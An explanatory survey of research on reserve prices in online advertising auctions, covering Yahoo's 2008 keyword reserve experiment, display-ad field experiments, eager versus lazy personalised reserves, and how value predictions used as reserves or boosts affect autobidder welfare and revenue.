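A reserve price can replace some of the competition that an auction lacks. Myerson's formula gives the best reserve for a seller that knows the distribution of advertisers' values, but a real platform has to estimate that distribution from bids. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) describes an experiment in which Yahoo did this in 2008 for almost half a million search keywords. Before that, every keyword had the same reserve, which had risen by trial and error from 1 cent per click in 1998 to 5 cents in 2001 and 10 cents in 2003.

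### Why reserves matter more on a search page

With one slot, a reserve matters less as more advertisers compete. With six advertisers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, the optimal reserve of 1/2 adds only 0.3 percent to revenue.

A search page has several slots, which weakens competition. Suppose two advertisers compete for two slots, and the lower slot brings 0.7 clicks for every click in the top one. Without a reserve, each advertiser gets at least 0.7 clicks for free and competes only for the other 0.3, so revenue is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. A reserve of 1/2 raises revenue to 0.475. With six advertisers and six slots, each bringing 0.7 times the clicks of the one above, the same reserve still raises revenue by 45 percent.

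Part of this gain comes only after advertisers change their bids. *Optimal Auction Design and Equilibrium Selection in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Edelman and Schwarz, 2010) separates the direct effect of a higher reserve from its indirect effects. In the earlier example, three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2, and the slots bring 200 and 100 clicks an hour. In the GSP equilibrium without a reserve, the top advertiser pays $3 per click and the second pays $2.

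A $3 reserve immediately raises the price of the lower slot to $3, which adds $100 in revenue. The $4 advertiser now gains less from that slot, so it competes harder for the top one by raising its bid from $3 to $3.50. The top advertiser then pays $3.50 per click, which adds another $100. If advertisers never updated their bids, the search engine would get only half the gain.

### A reserve for each keyword

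Yahoo chose 461,648 keywords, leaving out those with too few searches or bidders for a reliable estimate. It then worked out a reserve for each one:

1. Over several weeks, Yahoo recorded the average number of advertisers, their average bid and the standard deviation of their bids. It ignored the highest bid in each auction, because that bid doesn't affect what its owner pays and theory doesn't pin it down.
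2. It assumed that values followed a lognormal distribution, in which most values are low and a few are much higher. For many combinations of mean, standard deviation and number of advertisers, it drew several hundred sets of values and calculated the equilibrium GSP bids under the old 10-cent reserve.
3. It picked the combination whose simulated bids best matched the three recorded statistics. The number of advertisers was one of the unknowns, since anyone who valued a click at less than 10 cents was missing from the data.
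4. It calculated the reserve at which an advertiser's virtual value would be zero.

The median estimate was 20 cents. A tenth of the estimates were below about 9 cents and a tenth were above 72 cents, so if the model is right, the old reserve was too low for almost 90 percent of keywords.

The model assumed that all ads had the same chance of a click in a given slot, and that clicks fell from slot to slot along the same curve for every keyword. It also left out ads that Yahoo showed on a keyword because their owners had bid on a closely related one.

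Yahoo therefore moved only part of the way to the estimated optimum. For most keywords it randomly chose a weight w of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 and set the reserve at

w × (estimated optimal reserve) + (1 − w) × 10 cents.

A keyword with an estimate of 37 cents and a weight of 0.5 got a reserve of 23.5 cents, halfway between the old reserve of 10 cents and the estimate. In a simulation of such a keyword with six advertisers, the old reserve earned 86 percent of the maximum revenue and the halfway reserve earned 96 percent. Setting a reserve too high could reduce revenue considerably more than setting it too low by the same amount. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that this difference may partly explain why earlier studies of other auctions repeatedly found reserves below the theoretical optimum.

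Finally, Yahoo adjusted each reserve for ad quality, so an ad with a higher quality score faced a lower reserve per click. Two advertisers on the same keyword could therefore face different reserves, even though Yahoo made its economic estimates for each keyword and did not predict each advertiser's value.

### What happened to revenue

Yahoo randomly assigned 438,632 keywords to the new reserves and left 23,016 at 10 cents as a control group. The control group was small partly because a pilot had suggested that Yahoo would earn less from keywords without the new reserves. The experiment compared 30 days in May and June 2008 with 30 days in August, after Yahoo had phased in the reserves and advertisers' grace periods had ended.

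The new reserves removed an average of 0.91 ads from each page relative to the control group. Revenue per keyword rose by almost 13 percent, but leaving out a single control keyword cuts that estimate to around 8 percent. The number of searches for a keyword can change a lot in two months. By August, for example, Father's Day and the basketball play-offs had passed and the Beijing Olympics had begun.

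Ostrovsky and Schwarz therefore calculated the change in revenue per search and applied it to each keyword's earlier number of searches. They estimated a revenue gain of 2.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 3.8 percent. They also conclude in the journal version (2023) that revenue increased substantially.

| Keywords | Share of revenue | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
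| All | 100% | +2.7% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | 19% | −2.2% |
| 10 or more searches a day | 81% | +3.3% |
| Estimated optimal reserve below 20 cents | 7% | −9.2% |
| Estimated optimal reserve of 20 cents or more | 93% | +3.8% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | 14% | about +10% |
| 5.5 or more advertisers on average | 86% | about +2.5% |

Auction theory predicts the larger gain on keywords with few advertisers. The quality adjustment may have caused the losses on keywords where the estimated reserve was close to the old one. For example, a keyword's reserve might rise from 10 to 12 cents while the advertisers with the most clickable ads, who may also be willing to pay the most, end up with reserves below 10 cents.

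Yahoo had less data on rarely searched keywords, so its estimates for them were probably worse. Advertisers may also have neglected their bids on these keywords. If so, Yahoo lost the ads that no longer met the reserve, and the remaining advertisers did not raise their bids as expected.

The three weights produced no systematic difference in revenue. That fits the simulations, in which revenue is nearly flat close to the optimum, but it also means the experiment can't show exactly where the optimum was.

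The experiment also doesn't show how much welfare changed, because Yahoo never observed what a click was worth to any advertiser. An advertiser that left the page rather than raise its bid presumably valued a click at less than its new reserve, so the loss from each missing click was presumably less than that reserve. Advertisers paid more in total for fewer ads, so their surplus probably fell by more than Yahoo gained, unless the remaining ads picked up enough extra clicks. The paper reports effects on the number of ads and on revenue, but not on clicks.

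Advertisers had several weeks to react before August, so the 2.7 percent figure already includes their first responses. Sue Decker, then Yahoo's president, told investors that revenue per search had grown 11 percent year over year in the third quarter of 2008, and that the reserve-price project was probably the most important reason. This is some evidence that the gain lasted at least a few months, though a year-over-year comparison has no control group.

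One month of data can't show whether advertisers later moved their budgets to other search engines, or how they would respond if they expected Yahoo to keep recalculating reserves from their bids. Ostrovsky and Schwarz point out that Yahoo could have removed advertisers' incentive to change their bids to influence their own reserves by basing each advertiser's reserve only on other advertisers' bids. However, Yahoo wanted the same quality-adjusted reserve for everyone on a keyword, and one advertiser's bids have little effect on that reserve when there are many others.

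### Display ads and the need for a minimum number of impressions

Choi and Mela (2018), in *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, found a much larger gain at one of the ten largest online publishers in the United States. The publisher sold display ads through second-price auctions on an exchange and had no reserve price.

The experiment used 12 pairs of similar ad spaces. One pair, for example, was two desktop ad spaces of the same size on the same site, one visible without scrolling and the other further down. One space in each pair, chosen at random, got a reserve price. The experiment compared a period without reserves, from 1 August to 15 October 2017, with a period when the chosen spaces had them, from 19 October to 3 December.

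Revenue per thousand impressions (showings of an ad) offered, including unsold ones, rose from 0.38 to 0.49 in the ad spaces with reserves and fell from 0.34 to 0.33 in the others. The paper rescales these amounts to keep them confidential. The net gain of 0.12 is 32 percent of the initial 0.38. The published version, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, reports a gain of 35 percent over a zero reserve.

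The different starting points explain some of the gap between 35 percent and Yahoo's 2.7 percent, because Yahoo already had a 10-cent reserve. In its simulation of a keyword with six advertisers and an optimal reserve of 37 cents, adding a 10-cent reserve alone raised revenue by about 15 percent.

Like Yahoo's, these reserves were the same for all advertisers, which the publisher wanted because it considered this fairer and simpler. Choi and Mela calculated a reserve for each site and type of ad, assuming that advertisers bid truthfully and treat each auction separately.

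The experiment also gave evidence against the assumption of truthful bidding used to set the reserves. A truthful bidder in a second-price auction ignores the reserve unless it exceeds the bidder's value. But advertisers raised their bids by an average of 6 cents per thousand impressions after the reserves took effect. They also paid more in total, while the number of impressions they won didn't change measurably. The bid data cover only advertisers who shared their bids with the publisher, and these made up 82 percent of advertisers but only about 16 percent of revenue.

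The best-fitting explanation is that some advertisers need a minimum number of impressions. Suppose an advertiser values every impression at $3 per thousand, and the highest rival bid is uniform between $0 and $10. A truthful bid of $3 wins 30 percent of auctions. If the advertiser needs 40 percent, it has to bid $4 and accept a loss on the impressions that cost more than $3. In Choi and Mela's model, such an advertiser always bids its value plus a fixed premium just large enough to reach the target. A reserve price that shuts it out of the impressions it values least makes the target harder to reach, so the advertiser raises the premium.

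They estimate that 19 percent of advertisers needed such a premium with no reserve, and 32 percent would need one at the best reserve. The average premium would rise from about 20 to 25 percent of an impression's value. An advertiser that needs impressions is less likely to leave when the reserve rises, so the publisher can charge more. Reserves that ignore this need are 27 percent too low on average, and correcting them would raise revenue by about nine more percentage points. The publisher later tested this prediction in a second field experiment, which used data from 2019 according to the Fuqua School of Business article *How Websites Could Make More Money Selling Display Ads*. Revenue tended to be highest near the reserves the model had recommended.

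A minimum-impression target also makes it harder to learn values from bids. Advertisers struggling to reach their targets bid above their values, so a platform that treats bids as values would overestimate what impressions are worth to them. Welfare can also fall, even if every impression sells, because an advertiser bidding above its value can beat a rival who values the impression more.

Advertisers had more than six weeks to respond in the first experiment, and their initial response increased the publisher's gain. If many of them had moved to the ad spaces without reserves, revenue there should have risen, but it fell slightly. They might still move to other publishers over a longer period. The percentages come from second-price auctions, and display exchanges have since largely switched to first-price rules, where a reserve works mainly by limiting how far below their values advertisers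 can bid.

Other buyers lower their bids when reserves rise. Golrezaei, Lobel and Paes Leme (2018), in *Auction Design for ROI-Constrained Buyers*, found that a significant set of buyers did this in a field experiment that randomised reserves on Google's ad exchange. Their explanation is that these buyers require a minimum return on investment. Suppose a buyer wants at least $2 of value for every dollar it spends, and two impressions, each worth $4 to it, cost $1 and $3. It can buy both, getting $8 of value for $4. If a reserve raises the cheaper price to $2, both together cost $5, so the buyer has to bid below $3 and give up the $3 impression. Its spending falls from $4 to $2. If a publisher has many such buyers, its initial gains from reserves could shrink as they adjust their bids.

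### Lazy and eager personalised reserves

When each advertiser has its own reserve price, the platform has to decide whether to check the reserves before or after it picks a winner. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) compares the two approaches. An auction with lazy reserves picks the highest bidder and then checks only that bidder's reserve. If the bid is below that reserve, nobody gets the slot. An auction with eager reserves first removes every bidder whose bid is below its reserve and then runs a second-price auction among the rest.

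In their example, A bids 7, B bids 5 and C bids 3.

| Reserves for A, B and C | Lazy | Eager |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1 and 2 | No sale | B wins and pays 3 |
| 2, 6 and 1 | A wins and pays 5 | A wins and pays 3 |

Eager reserves earn more in the top row because the slot can still go to B when A's reserve exceeds A's bid. Lazy reserves earn more in the bottom row because B's bid still sets A's price, even though B could not have won. Under both versions, bidders do best by bidding their true values.

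Given the same reserves and bids, welfare is never lower with eager reserves than with lazy ones. The highest bidder wins under both if it meets its reserve, but if it doesn't, another bidder can win only under eager reserves.

Either eager or lazy reserves can earn more revenue, but the best reserves of each kind always earn at least half as much as the best of the other. If advertisers' values are independent, or if the advertisers are interchangeable, the best eager reserves earn at least as much as the best lazy ones. They can earn nearly twice as much even with identical advertisers. Suppose each of 100 advertisers values a slot at $100 with probability 1 in 10,000 and at $1 otherwise. Lazy reserves earn about $1 per auction. An eager auction can set a reserve of $100 for 99 of the advertisers and $1 for the last one, who takes the slot when none of the others will pay $100. This earns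 almost $2 per auction.

Neither version matches Myerson's optimal auction when advertisers' value distributions differ, because both rank by bid instead of by virtual value. Platforms may still prefer these versions because they need less information about the distributions, and because a bidder that meets its reserve never loses to a lower bidder.

### Calculating personalised reserves from past bids

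Lazy reserves are easy to calculate from past bids, because each advertiser's reserve matters only in auctions where that advertiser bid the most. Suppose an advertiser had the highest bid in three auctions, with bids of 10, 9 and 5 cents, and the second-highest bids were 4, 6 and 3 cents. Without a reserve, it would have paid 13 cents in total. A reserve of 5 cents raises this to 16 cents, and a reserve of 9 cents raises it to 18 cents, although the slot in the third auction then goes unsold. The seller needs to consider only the recorded highest and second-highest bids as possible reserves, since it can always raise a reserve between two of them to the next one without losing a sale. An algorithm can do this for all advertisers in time nearly proportional to the number of auctions.

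With eager reserves, removing one advertiser changes what another pays, so the platform can't set each reserve separately. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large set of bids. As an approximation, a platform can calculate the best lazy reserves and apply them eagerly. Either that auction or one with no reserves is guaranteed to earn at least half as much as the best lazy auction.

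Paes Leme and colleagues tried this on bids sent to a large ad exchange during part of one day, for the five ad slots with the most traffic. Using the same reserves eagerly instead of lazily made the revenue gain 13 to 25 percent larger and the welfare loss 30 to 40 percent smaller. (One sentence in the paper says that eager reserves lose more welfare, but its own figures and theory show the opposite.)

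These percentages compare the two versions with each other, so they don't measure how much either added to total revenue. The simulation also kept every bid fixed, so it left out advertisers' responses to the reserves, and it appears to have tested the reserves on the same bids used to set them. Its gains are the least certain to last, especially since each advertiser could lower its own reserve by bidding less.

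### Tests that point the wrong way

A platform could try to measure such responses with an A/B test. If it applies reserves in a small random share of auctions, each advertiser faces them too rarely to have much reason to change its bids. Advertisers are more likely to react if the platform applies reserves to a random share of them in all their auctions. But with eager reserves, this second design can make a profitable policy look harmful even when no advertiser changes its bids.

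Take two advertisers with values uniform between 0 and 1, and apply the optimal reserve of 1/2 to neither, one or both of them.

| Advertisers with a reserve | Revenue, eager | Revenue, lazy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8/24 | 8/24 |
| One | 7/24 | 9/24 |
| Both | 10/24 | 10/24 |

If only A has an eager reserve of 1/2, A drops out whenever its value is below 1/2, and B then gets the slot and pays nothing. A test on one of the two advertisers would therefore show a 12.5 percent revenue loss, even though setting the reserve for both would raise revenue by 25 percent. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that, for any number of advertisers with independent values from the same regular distribution, adding eager reserves one advertiser at a time never raises revenue until the last advertiser gets one.

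Lazy reserves avoid this problem because A's bid still sets B's price. Revenue rises in proportion to the share of advertisers with a reserve, so a platform can scale up the result of a partial test. In the exchange data, revenue with eager reserves generally rose as more advertisers got them, but it fell at several points when another group was added.

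## Value predictions as reserve prices and boosts when software bids for advertisers

When advertisers maximise value minus payment, reserves set just below their values only move money from them to the platform. With autobidders, the same reserves can also raise welfare. An autobidder manages its total spending rather than its profit on each slot, so it sometimes pays more for a slot than the slot is worth and outbids an advertiser who values it more. Reserves and boosts based on value predictions can make such overbidding too expensive.

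This matters in practice because autobidders handle more than 80 percent of online ad traffic, according to *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022).

### What an autobidder maximises

Some autobidders bid to meet a target average cost per sale. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, others have a target return on ad spend, which also accounts for the value of each sale. The software may belong to the ad platform or to another company.

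In the standard model, an autobidder wins as much total value as it can while keeping its total payment no higher than that value. If the advertiser's target is $10 per sale, each sale counts as $10 of value, so a slot with a 5 percent chance of a sale is worth 50 cents. The autobidder can pay 70 cents for this slot if it pays at least 20 cents less than the total value of the other slots it wins.

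Value in this model is therefore what the advertiser has authorised the software to spend, which may be less than what the advertiser earns. A platform can thus take all the welfare the model measures and leave advertisers with a profit. For example, if an advertiser earns $20 from a sale and its target is $10, it makes $10 when the platform collects $10 for that sale.

In a truthful auction, an autobidder can bid optimally by multiplying all its values by the same number. It buys the slots with the lowest price per dollar of value first, then moves to more expensive ones until its savings run out. If the most expensive slot it can afford costs $1.50 per dollar of value, bidding 1.5 times its value everywhere wins that slot and all the cheaper ones. An autobidder has no reason to use a multiplier below 1, because raising a bid to the slot's value only adds slots that cost no more than they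 are worth.

If two advertisers have values uniform between 0 and 1 and their autobidders bid these values, welfare is 2/3 and revenue is 1/3. Both advertisers pay less than the value they win, so their autobidders raise their multipliers until each bids twice its advertiser's value. The advertiser with the higher value still wins, and revenue doubles to 2/3.

Value predictions can't raise welfare or revenue here. If the platform sets each reserve at γ times the advertiser's value, winners pay more when their rival's bid is below the reserve. The autobidders therefore lower their multipliers to 1 + √(1 − γ²), which is about 1.87 when γ is 0.5, and welfare and revenue both stay at 2/3. Balseiro, Deng and colleagues note in *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* that the same holds whenever advertisers' values are independent and follow the same distribution. In any symmetric equilibrium,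 all advertisers use the same multiplier, so the one with the highest value already wins each auction and revenue already equals the winners' total value.

### How an autobidder wins a slot it barely values

Predictions become useful when advertisers have different multipliers. Suppose slot 1 is worth $1 to advertiser A and nothing to B, while slot 2 is worth 10 cents to A and $1 to B. The platform sells each slot in a separate second-price auction, which is equivalent to VCG for a single slot.

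Nobody else wants slot 1, so A gets it for free and has $1 to spare. A's autobidder can then bid $1.20 for slot 2 by using a multiplier of 12. If B bids $1, A wins and pays $1 in total for slots worth $1.10 to it. To win slot 2, B would have to pay $1.20 for something worth $1, with no savings elsewhere to cover the difference. Welfare is $1.10, although giving each slot to the advertiser who values it most would yield $2.

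If A's value for slot 2 were close to zero, welfare would be about half of the maximum. *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* (2022) cites a general result that equilibrium welfare is at least half of the maximum when all advertisers use optimal autobidders in VCG auctions.

A slot's rightful winner is the advertiser who values it most. Let R be the total value of the slots that go to their rightful winners, and let M be the total value the other slots would have had for their rightful winners. Welfare is at least R. Every autobidder bids at least its value, so anyone who takes a slot from its rightful winner pays at least that winner's value for it. Total payments are therefore at least M, and since no autobidder pays more than the value it receives, welfare is also at least M. Adding the two inequalities shows that welfare is at least half of R + M, the maximum.

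A better outcome is also stable. If B's multiplier is 1.2 from the start and A's is low, A would have to pay $1.20 to win slot 2, more than the two slots together are worth to it. Each slot then goes to its rightful winner. The result can therefore depend on the software's starting multipliers, and Aggarwal and colleagues describe research showing that a system of three autobidders may cycle forever.

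### Two ways to stop A

If the platform instead sets each reserve at half the advertiser's true value, A has to pay 50 cents for slot 1 and has 50 cents to spare. Taking slot 2 from B would cost A at least $1 for 10 cents of value, and A can't cover that loss of at least 90 cents. B therefore wins slot 2, and welfare rises to $2.

B gains, but it is less clear whether A does. A's autobidder wins 10 cents less value, while its spending falls from $1 to 50 cents. An advertiser that cares about profit may therefore prefer to have its own autobidder constrained.

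In *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World*, Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021) proposed basing boosts on each advertiser's value. With boosts equal to the full value, B's score for slot 2 is at least $2. A's boost is only 10 cents, so A would have to pay at least $1.90 for the slot. The boost makes B harder to beat, rather than taking away A's savings as the reserve did.

| Auction | Welfare | Revenue |
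|---|---|---|
| No predictions, A takes slot 2 | $1.10 | $1.00 |
| No predictions, B keeps slot 2 | $2.00 | $0.10 to $1.00 |
| Reserves at half of each value | $2.00 | $1.00 to $1.50 |
| Boosts equal to each value | $2.00 | $0 to $1.00 |

The revenue ranges depend on how much A bids for slot 2. With boosts, the platform may collect nothing, because A gets slot 1 for free and B's boost can cancel everything B would otherwise pay for slot 2.

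### What the predictions guarantee

Balseiro and colleagues prove guarantees for any number of advertisers and VCG auctions. The guarantees for reserves require each prediction to be at least γ times the true value and no higher than the true value. The percentages below are shares of the highest possible welfare, which is also the highest possible revenue because no autobidder pays more in total than the value it receives.

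| Use of predictions in VCG | Welfare guarantee | Revenue guarantee | With γ = 0.5 | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | None | 50% welfare | 50% welfare |
| Reserves | 1/(2 − γ) | γ | 67% welfare, 50% revenue | 91% welfare, 90% revenue |
| Boosts | 1/(2 − γ) | None | 67% welfare | 91% welfare |
| Reserves and boosts | (1 + γ)/2 | γ | 75% welfare, 50% revenue | 95% welfare, 90% revenue |

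The proof for reserves extends the argument with R and M. Rightful winners now pay at least γ times their value, so total payments are at least γR + M. Welfare is at least as large as payments, and it is also at least R. Adding 1 − γ times the second inequality to the first gives

(2 − γ) × welfare ≥ R + M.

Revenue is at least γR + M, which is no less than γ times the maximum R + M.

Boosts raise the price of taking a slot from its rightful winner. If each boost also lies between γ and 1 times the advertiser's value, the rightful winner's score is at least 1 + γ times its value. The advertiser who takes the slot pays at least that score minus its own boost, which is at most its own value. If w is the total value that such advertisers get from the slots they took, payments are at least γR + (1 + γ)M − w, and welfare is exactly R + w. Adding the two cancels w, so twice the welfare is at least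 (1 + γ)(R + M).

The guarantee for reserves is tight. If slot 1 is worth $2 to A instead of $1, and its reserve is half that value, A can pay $1 for slot 1 and another $1 for slot 2, because the two slots together are worth $2.10 to A. Welfare is then $2.10 out of a possible $3, and this share falls towards two thirds as A's value for slot 2 approaches zero.

These guarantees hold even if the autobidders never reach an equilibrium. The proof relies only on the autobidders bidding at least their values and not overspending in total. The guarantees also cover markets where some advertisers maximise value minus payment, even if the platform doesn't know which ones.

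Results for GSP are weaker. With the same boosts and reserves, Balseiro and colleagues get the same guarantees as for VCG if all advertisers are autobidders and each uses a single multiplier. If advertisers can bid in other ways, reserves alone guarantee a share γ of both welfare and revenue. This still improves on GSP without predictions, which Aggarwal and colleagues report has no general welfare guarantee if autobidders are assumed only to do at least as well as they would by bidding their values.

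### Overestimates and oversized boosts

Reserves above advertisers' values can lower welfare here too. With eager reserves, a reserve of $1.01 for slot 2 would exclude B and lower welfare back to $1.10. Unlike a profit-maximising advertiser, an autobidder could pay a reserve above its value if it had savings elsewhere, but B has none.

The platform can't avoid this by setting reserves above its predictions. Balseiro and colleagues consider one advertiser and one slot, where the prediction can be anywhere from γ times the advertiser's value to the full value. Any markup loses the sale when the prediction is exact. Without a markup, the platform may collect only γ times the value, so no reserve based on the prediction can guarantee more.

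Boosts tolerate overestimates because they never exclude anyone. The welfare guarantee depends on the ratio between the lowest and highest boosts relative to value. The platform has to make boosts large to get the guarantee in the table from them alone. With γ = 0.5, they range from one to two times each advertiser's value.

Deng and colleagues' 2021 paper shows that if predictions are exact and each boost is c times the advertiser's value, welfare is at least (c + 1)/(c + 2) of the maximum. That is two thirds for c = 1 and ten elevenths for c = 9. As c grows, the guarantee approaches the maximum, but the platform's revenue falls towards zero. In the paper's experiments, however, a well-chosen c raised both welfare and revenue.

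### Could a platform steer autobidders to a better outcome?

The example without predictions also has an efficient outcome, so a platform might try to calculate good multipliers and steer the autobidders to that outcome. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that calculating good multipliers is NP-hard in general. For second-price auctions, even deciding whether some equilibrium achieves noticeably more than half of the maximum welfare is NP-hard.

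The proof translates a puzzle known to be hard into an auction market. High and low multipliers stand for true and false, and small auctions between autobidders act as logic gates. For each unmet condition in the puzzle, one autobidder has savings left over and, like A, uses them to take a slot from an advertiser who values it far more. An equilibrium with high welfare would therefore give a solution to the puzzle. Finding such an equilibrium is hard even though finding some equilibrium in these markets is easy.

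Predictions solve part of the problem. With reserves of accuracy γ, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose welfare is within a factor smaller than 2/(1 + γ) of the best equilibrium's. For γ = 0.5, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 75 percent of the best equilibrium's welfare, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. Reserves alone guarantee 67 percent in every equilibrium, and whether a platform can efficiently guarantee a percentage between 67 and 75 is an open question.

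For revenue, the corresponding factor is 1/γ, so accurate reserves matter even more. Without predictions, getting within any constant factor of the best equilibrium's revenue is NP-hard. These results cover the hardest possible markets and don't rule out methods that work well on ordinary ones.

### A simulation with search-ad data

Worst-case guarantees don't show how much welfare a typical platform loses. Balseiro and colleagues ran simulated VCG auctions based on data from a major search engine, with artificial spending targets for the autobidders. After each round, an autobidder raised its multiplier if the value it received exceeded what it paid, and lowered it if it had overspent. The first 25 rounds used no predictions, and the next 25 added reserves, boosts or both.

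Each cell gives the share of the gap between the starting point and the maximum that a method closed, first for welfare and then for revenue.

| Method | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 37.4%, 28.2% | 47.9%, 39.4% | 58.6%, 54.1% |
| Boosts | 23.0%, 23.7% | 33.6%, 35.3% | 47.7%, 51.2% |
| Reserves and boosts | 55.4%, 44.9% | 63.2%, 52.9% | 67.6%, 59.9% |

Reserves did better than boosts at every level of accuracy, although the two have the same welfare guarantee. Reserves had no effect on welfare at first, because bids and winners stayed the same. Welfare rose once the autobidders lowered their multipliers towards 1 in response to higher costs. Boosts changed the winners immediately, but part of the welfare gain disappeared as the autobidders raised their multipliers in response to cheaper slots. A short experiment on a real platform could therefore underestimate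 the benefit of reserves and overestimate that of boosts.

Lower bids can have opposite effects for different sellers. In the field experiment by Golrezaei and colleagues on Google's ad exchange, buyers who lowered their bids reduced what a publisher could gain from higher reserves. In this simulation, lower bids return slots to the bidders who value them most.

The predictions in the simulation were more accurate than one would expect from the values of γ. For γ = 0.5, nearly all lay within a few percentage points of 75 percent of the true value. A platform's real errors would vary much more from one advertiser to another, and some predictions would be too high. The paper reports only shares of the gap, so closing 63 percent of it could mean a large increase in welfare or a tiny one. Balseiro and colleagues stress that they wanted to check their theory, not estimate what a real system would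 gain.

### First-price auctions without value predictions

A platform may be able to get the whole gain by changing only the pricing rule. In a first-price auction, an autobidder that applies a single multiplier to all its values bids exactly those values, because a multiplier above 1 would make it pay more than its slots are worth and one below 1 would lose it slots. In the example, A bids $1 for slot 1 and 10 cents for slot 2, and B bids $1 for slot 2. Welfare and revenue are both $2, which is more revenue than reserves at half of each value can raise.

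Badanidiyuru adds that advertisers in such an auction have no reason to misreport their targets to the autobidder. The platform still needs good predictions of clicks and sales, because the autobidders base their bids on them, but it doesn't have to estimate what each advertiser would pay.

This result depends on the single multiplier. If A's autobidder can choose each bid separately, it can bid 1 cent for slot 1 and $1.05 for slot 2. It wins both for $1.06, which is less than the $1.10 they are worth to it, and B can't respond without overpaying. Welfare is $1.10 again. Deng and colleagues proved in 2022 that with such flexible bidding, first-price auctions guarantee half of the maximum welfare, the same as second-price auctions.

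If some advertisers maximise value minus payment and others use autobidders, the first-price guarantee falls to about 46 percent, while the second-price guarantee stays at 50 percent. According to a formula in Aggarwal and colleagues' survey, prediction-based reserves with γ = 0.5 raise the first-price guarantee in this mixed market to about 65 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as predictions become exact.

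It is hard to say how often autobidders use a single multiplier. Doing so isn't generally their best strategy in a first-price auction, but a better one is difficult to work out. The assumption that they use one seems safest where the platform supplies the bidding software. It is much less convincing on display exchanges, where other companies' software competes to shade bids.

Budgets also weaken the first-price result. An autobidder that scales all its bids by a single multiplier may have to choose between winning nothing and exceeding its budget. Aggarwal and colleagues report that with n advertisers, welfare (counting each advertiser's value only up to its budget) may then fall to 1/n of that under the best allocation that doesn't split slots between advertisers. Letting autobidders set each bid separately restores the guarantee to one half.

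A platform could also calculate the best allocation directly instead of running an auction. Badanidiyuru shows that more detailed predictions would then never reduce welfare, even when advertisers have budgets. But the platform would need to know every advertiser's true target and budget, and advertisers could gain by misreporting them.

Another option that needs no predictions is to add randomness. *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting* studies an auction that sometimes gives the slot to the second-highest bidder when the top two bids are close. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, this guarantees about 53 percent of the maximum welfare with two bidders, and a first-price version guarantees about 56 percent. Reserves based on predictions match these guarantees with γ at only 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, for any number of bidders. Nobody has found a randomised auction without predictions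 that guarantees strictly more than half for every fixed number of bidders.

### What a single advertiser can count on

Higher total welfare doesn't necessarily help every advertiser. In the example's bad outcome, B loses everything while A's software wins slightly more value than it should. In *Individual Welfare Guarantees in the Autobidding World with Machine-learned Advice*, Deng, Golrezaei and colleagues (2022) study how much of its rightful value an advertiser is sure to keep, where rightful value is what it would receive if all slots went to the advertisers who value them most.

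Suppose the platform runs VCG auctions with reserves of accuracy γ, and the advertiser uses a multiplier α above 1. If S is its own rightful value and T is the total for everyone else, the share it keeps is at least

1 − (1 − γ)/(α − 1) × T/S.

For simplicity, suppose each auction has one slot. Let L be the value to the advertiser of the slots it loses to competitors. The competitors must pay at least αL for those slots, which are worth less than L to them. They therefore lose more than (α − 1)L and must make up that loss on their other slots. Those slots are worth at most T in total, and the reserves limit the competitors' savings on them to a fraction 1 − γ of their value. So (α − 1)L is at most (1 − γ)T, which gives the formula.

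Suppose an advertiser bids three times its values and its rightful value is a third of the total, so T/S is 2. Without predictions, the formula guarantees it none of its rightful value. With γ = 0.5, it keeps at least 1 − 0.5/2 × 2, or 50 percent, and with γ = 0.75, at least 75 percent.

Small advertisers get much less protection. If an advertiser's rightful value is a tenth of the total, T/S is 9 and the formula guarantees it nothing even with γ = 0.75, because the result is negative. Guaranteeing it half of its rightful value would take a γ of about 0.89. A tighter version of the formula counts only groups of competitors that could take this advertiser's slots. It improves the guarantee somewhat but is harder to calculate.

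The formula guarantees an advertiser more when its multiplier is higher, but the advertiser's spending constraint limits the multiplier, and reserves tend to lower it. In the symmetric example with two advertisers, reserves with γ = 0.5 lower the multiplier from 2 to 1.87. The formula then guarantees each advertiser 42 percent of its rightful value, compared with 50 percent at a multiplier of 2. Both advertisers keep all of their rightful value in this example, so the guarantee can be far below the real outcome.

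Deng and colleagues prove that no other truthful auction that treats equal bids equally can offer a better guarantee across all markets with predictions of the same accuracy. They construct a market where many competitors each get one uncontested slot and use the savings to bid against the same advertiser in a series of other auctions. The competitors take turns making the highest bid. Since the auction depends only on the bids, each competitor wins no more than one of the contested slots on average, which it can afford. The targeted advertiser gets no more than the VCG guarantee.

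This impossibility result covers randomised auctions. It doesn't cover first-price auctions or GSP, which aren't truthful, or auctions with boosts, which can treat two equal bids differently. For first-price auctions and GSP, the paper gives a separate guarantee that applies only if advertisers' values in each auction are far enough apart. If every value is at least twice the next lower one, predictions with γ of two thirds or less provide no guarantee. With γ = 0.9, the advertiser with a third of the total rightful value is guaranteed only 14 percent of it.

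Deng and colleagues also simulated VCG auctions using data from a search-ad platform. They drew each prediction at random from between γ times the true value and the true value itself, so no prediction was too high, and the errors varied more than in the simulation by Balseiro and colleagues. Without reserves, 17 percent of advertisers lost at least a fifth of their rightful value. With reserves, the share fell to 13 percent for γ = 0.25, 11 percent for γ = 0.5 and 8 percent for γ = 0.75, where the predictions were most accurate.

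## Reserve prices when some predictions are unrelated to the true value

Setting a reserve price slightly below an advertiser's value costs the platform little, but setting it slightly above can lose the whole sale. If only one advertiser wants each slot and the platform uses the predicted value as the reserve, it can therefore lose half of all sales even when predictions are very accurate, because a prediction may be as likely to be slightly too high as slightly too low.

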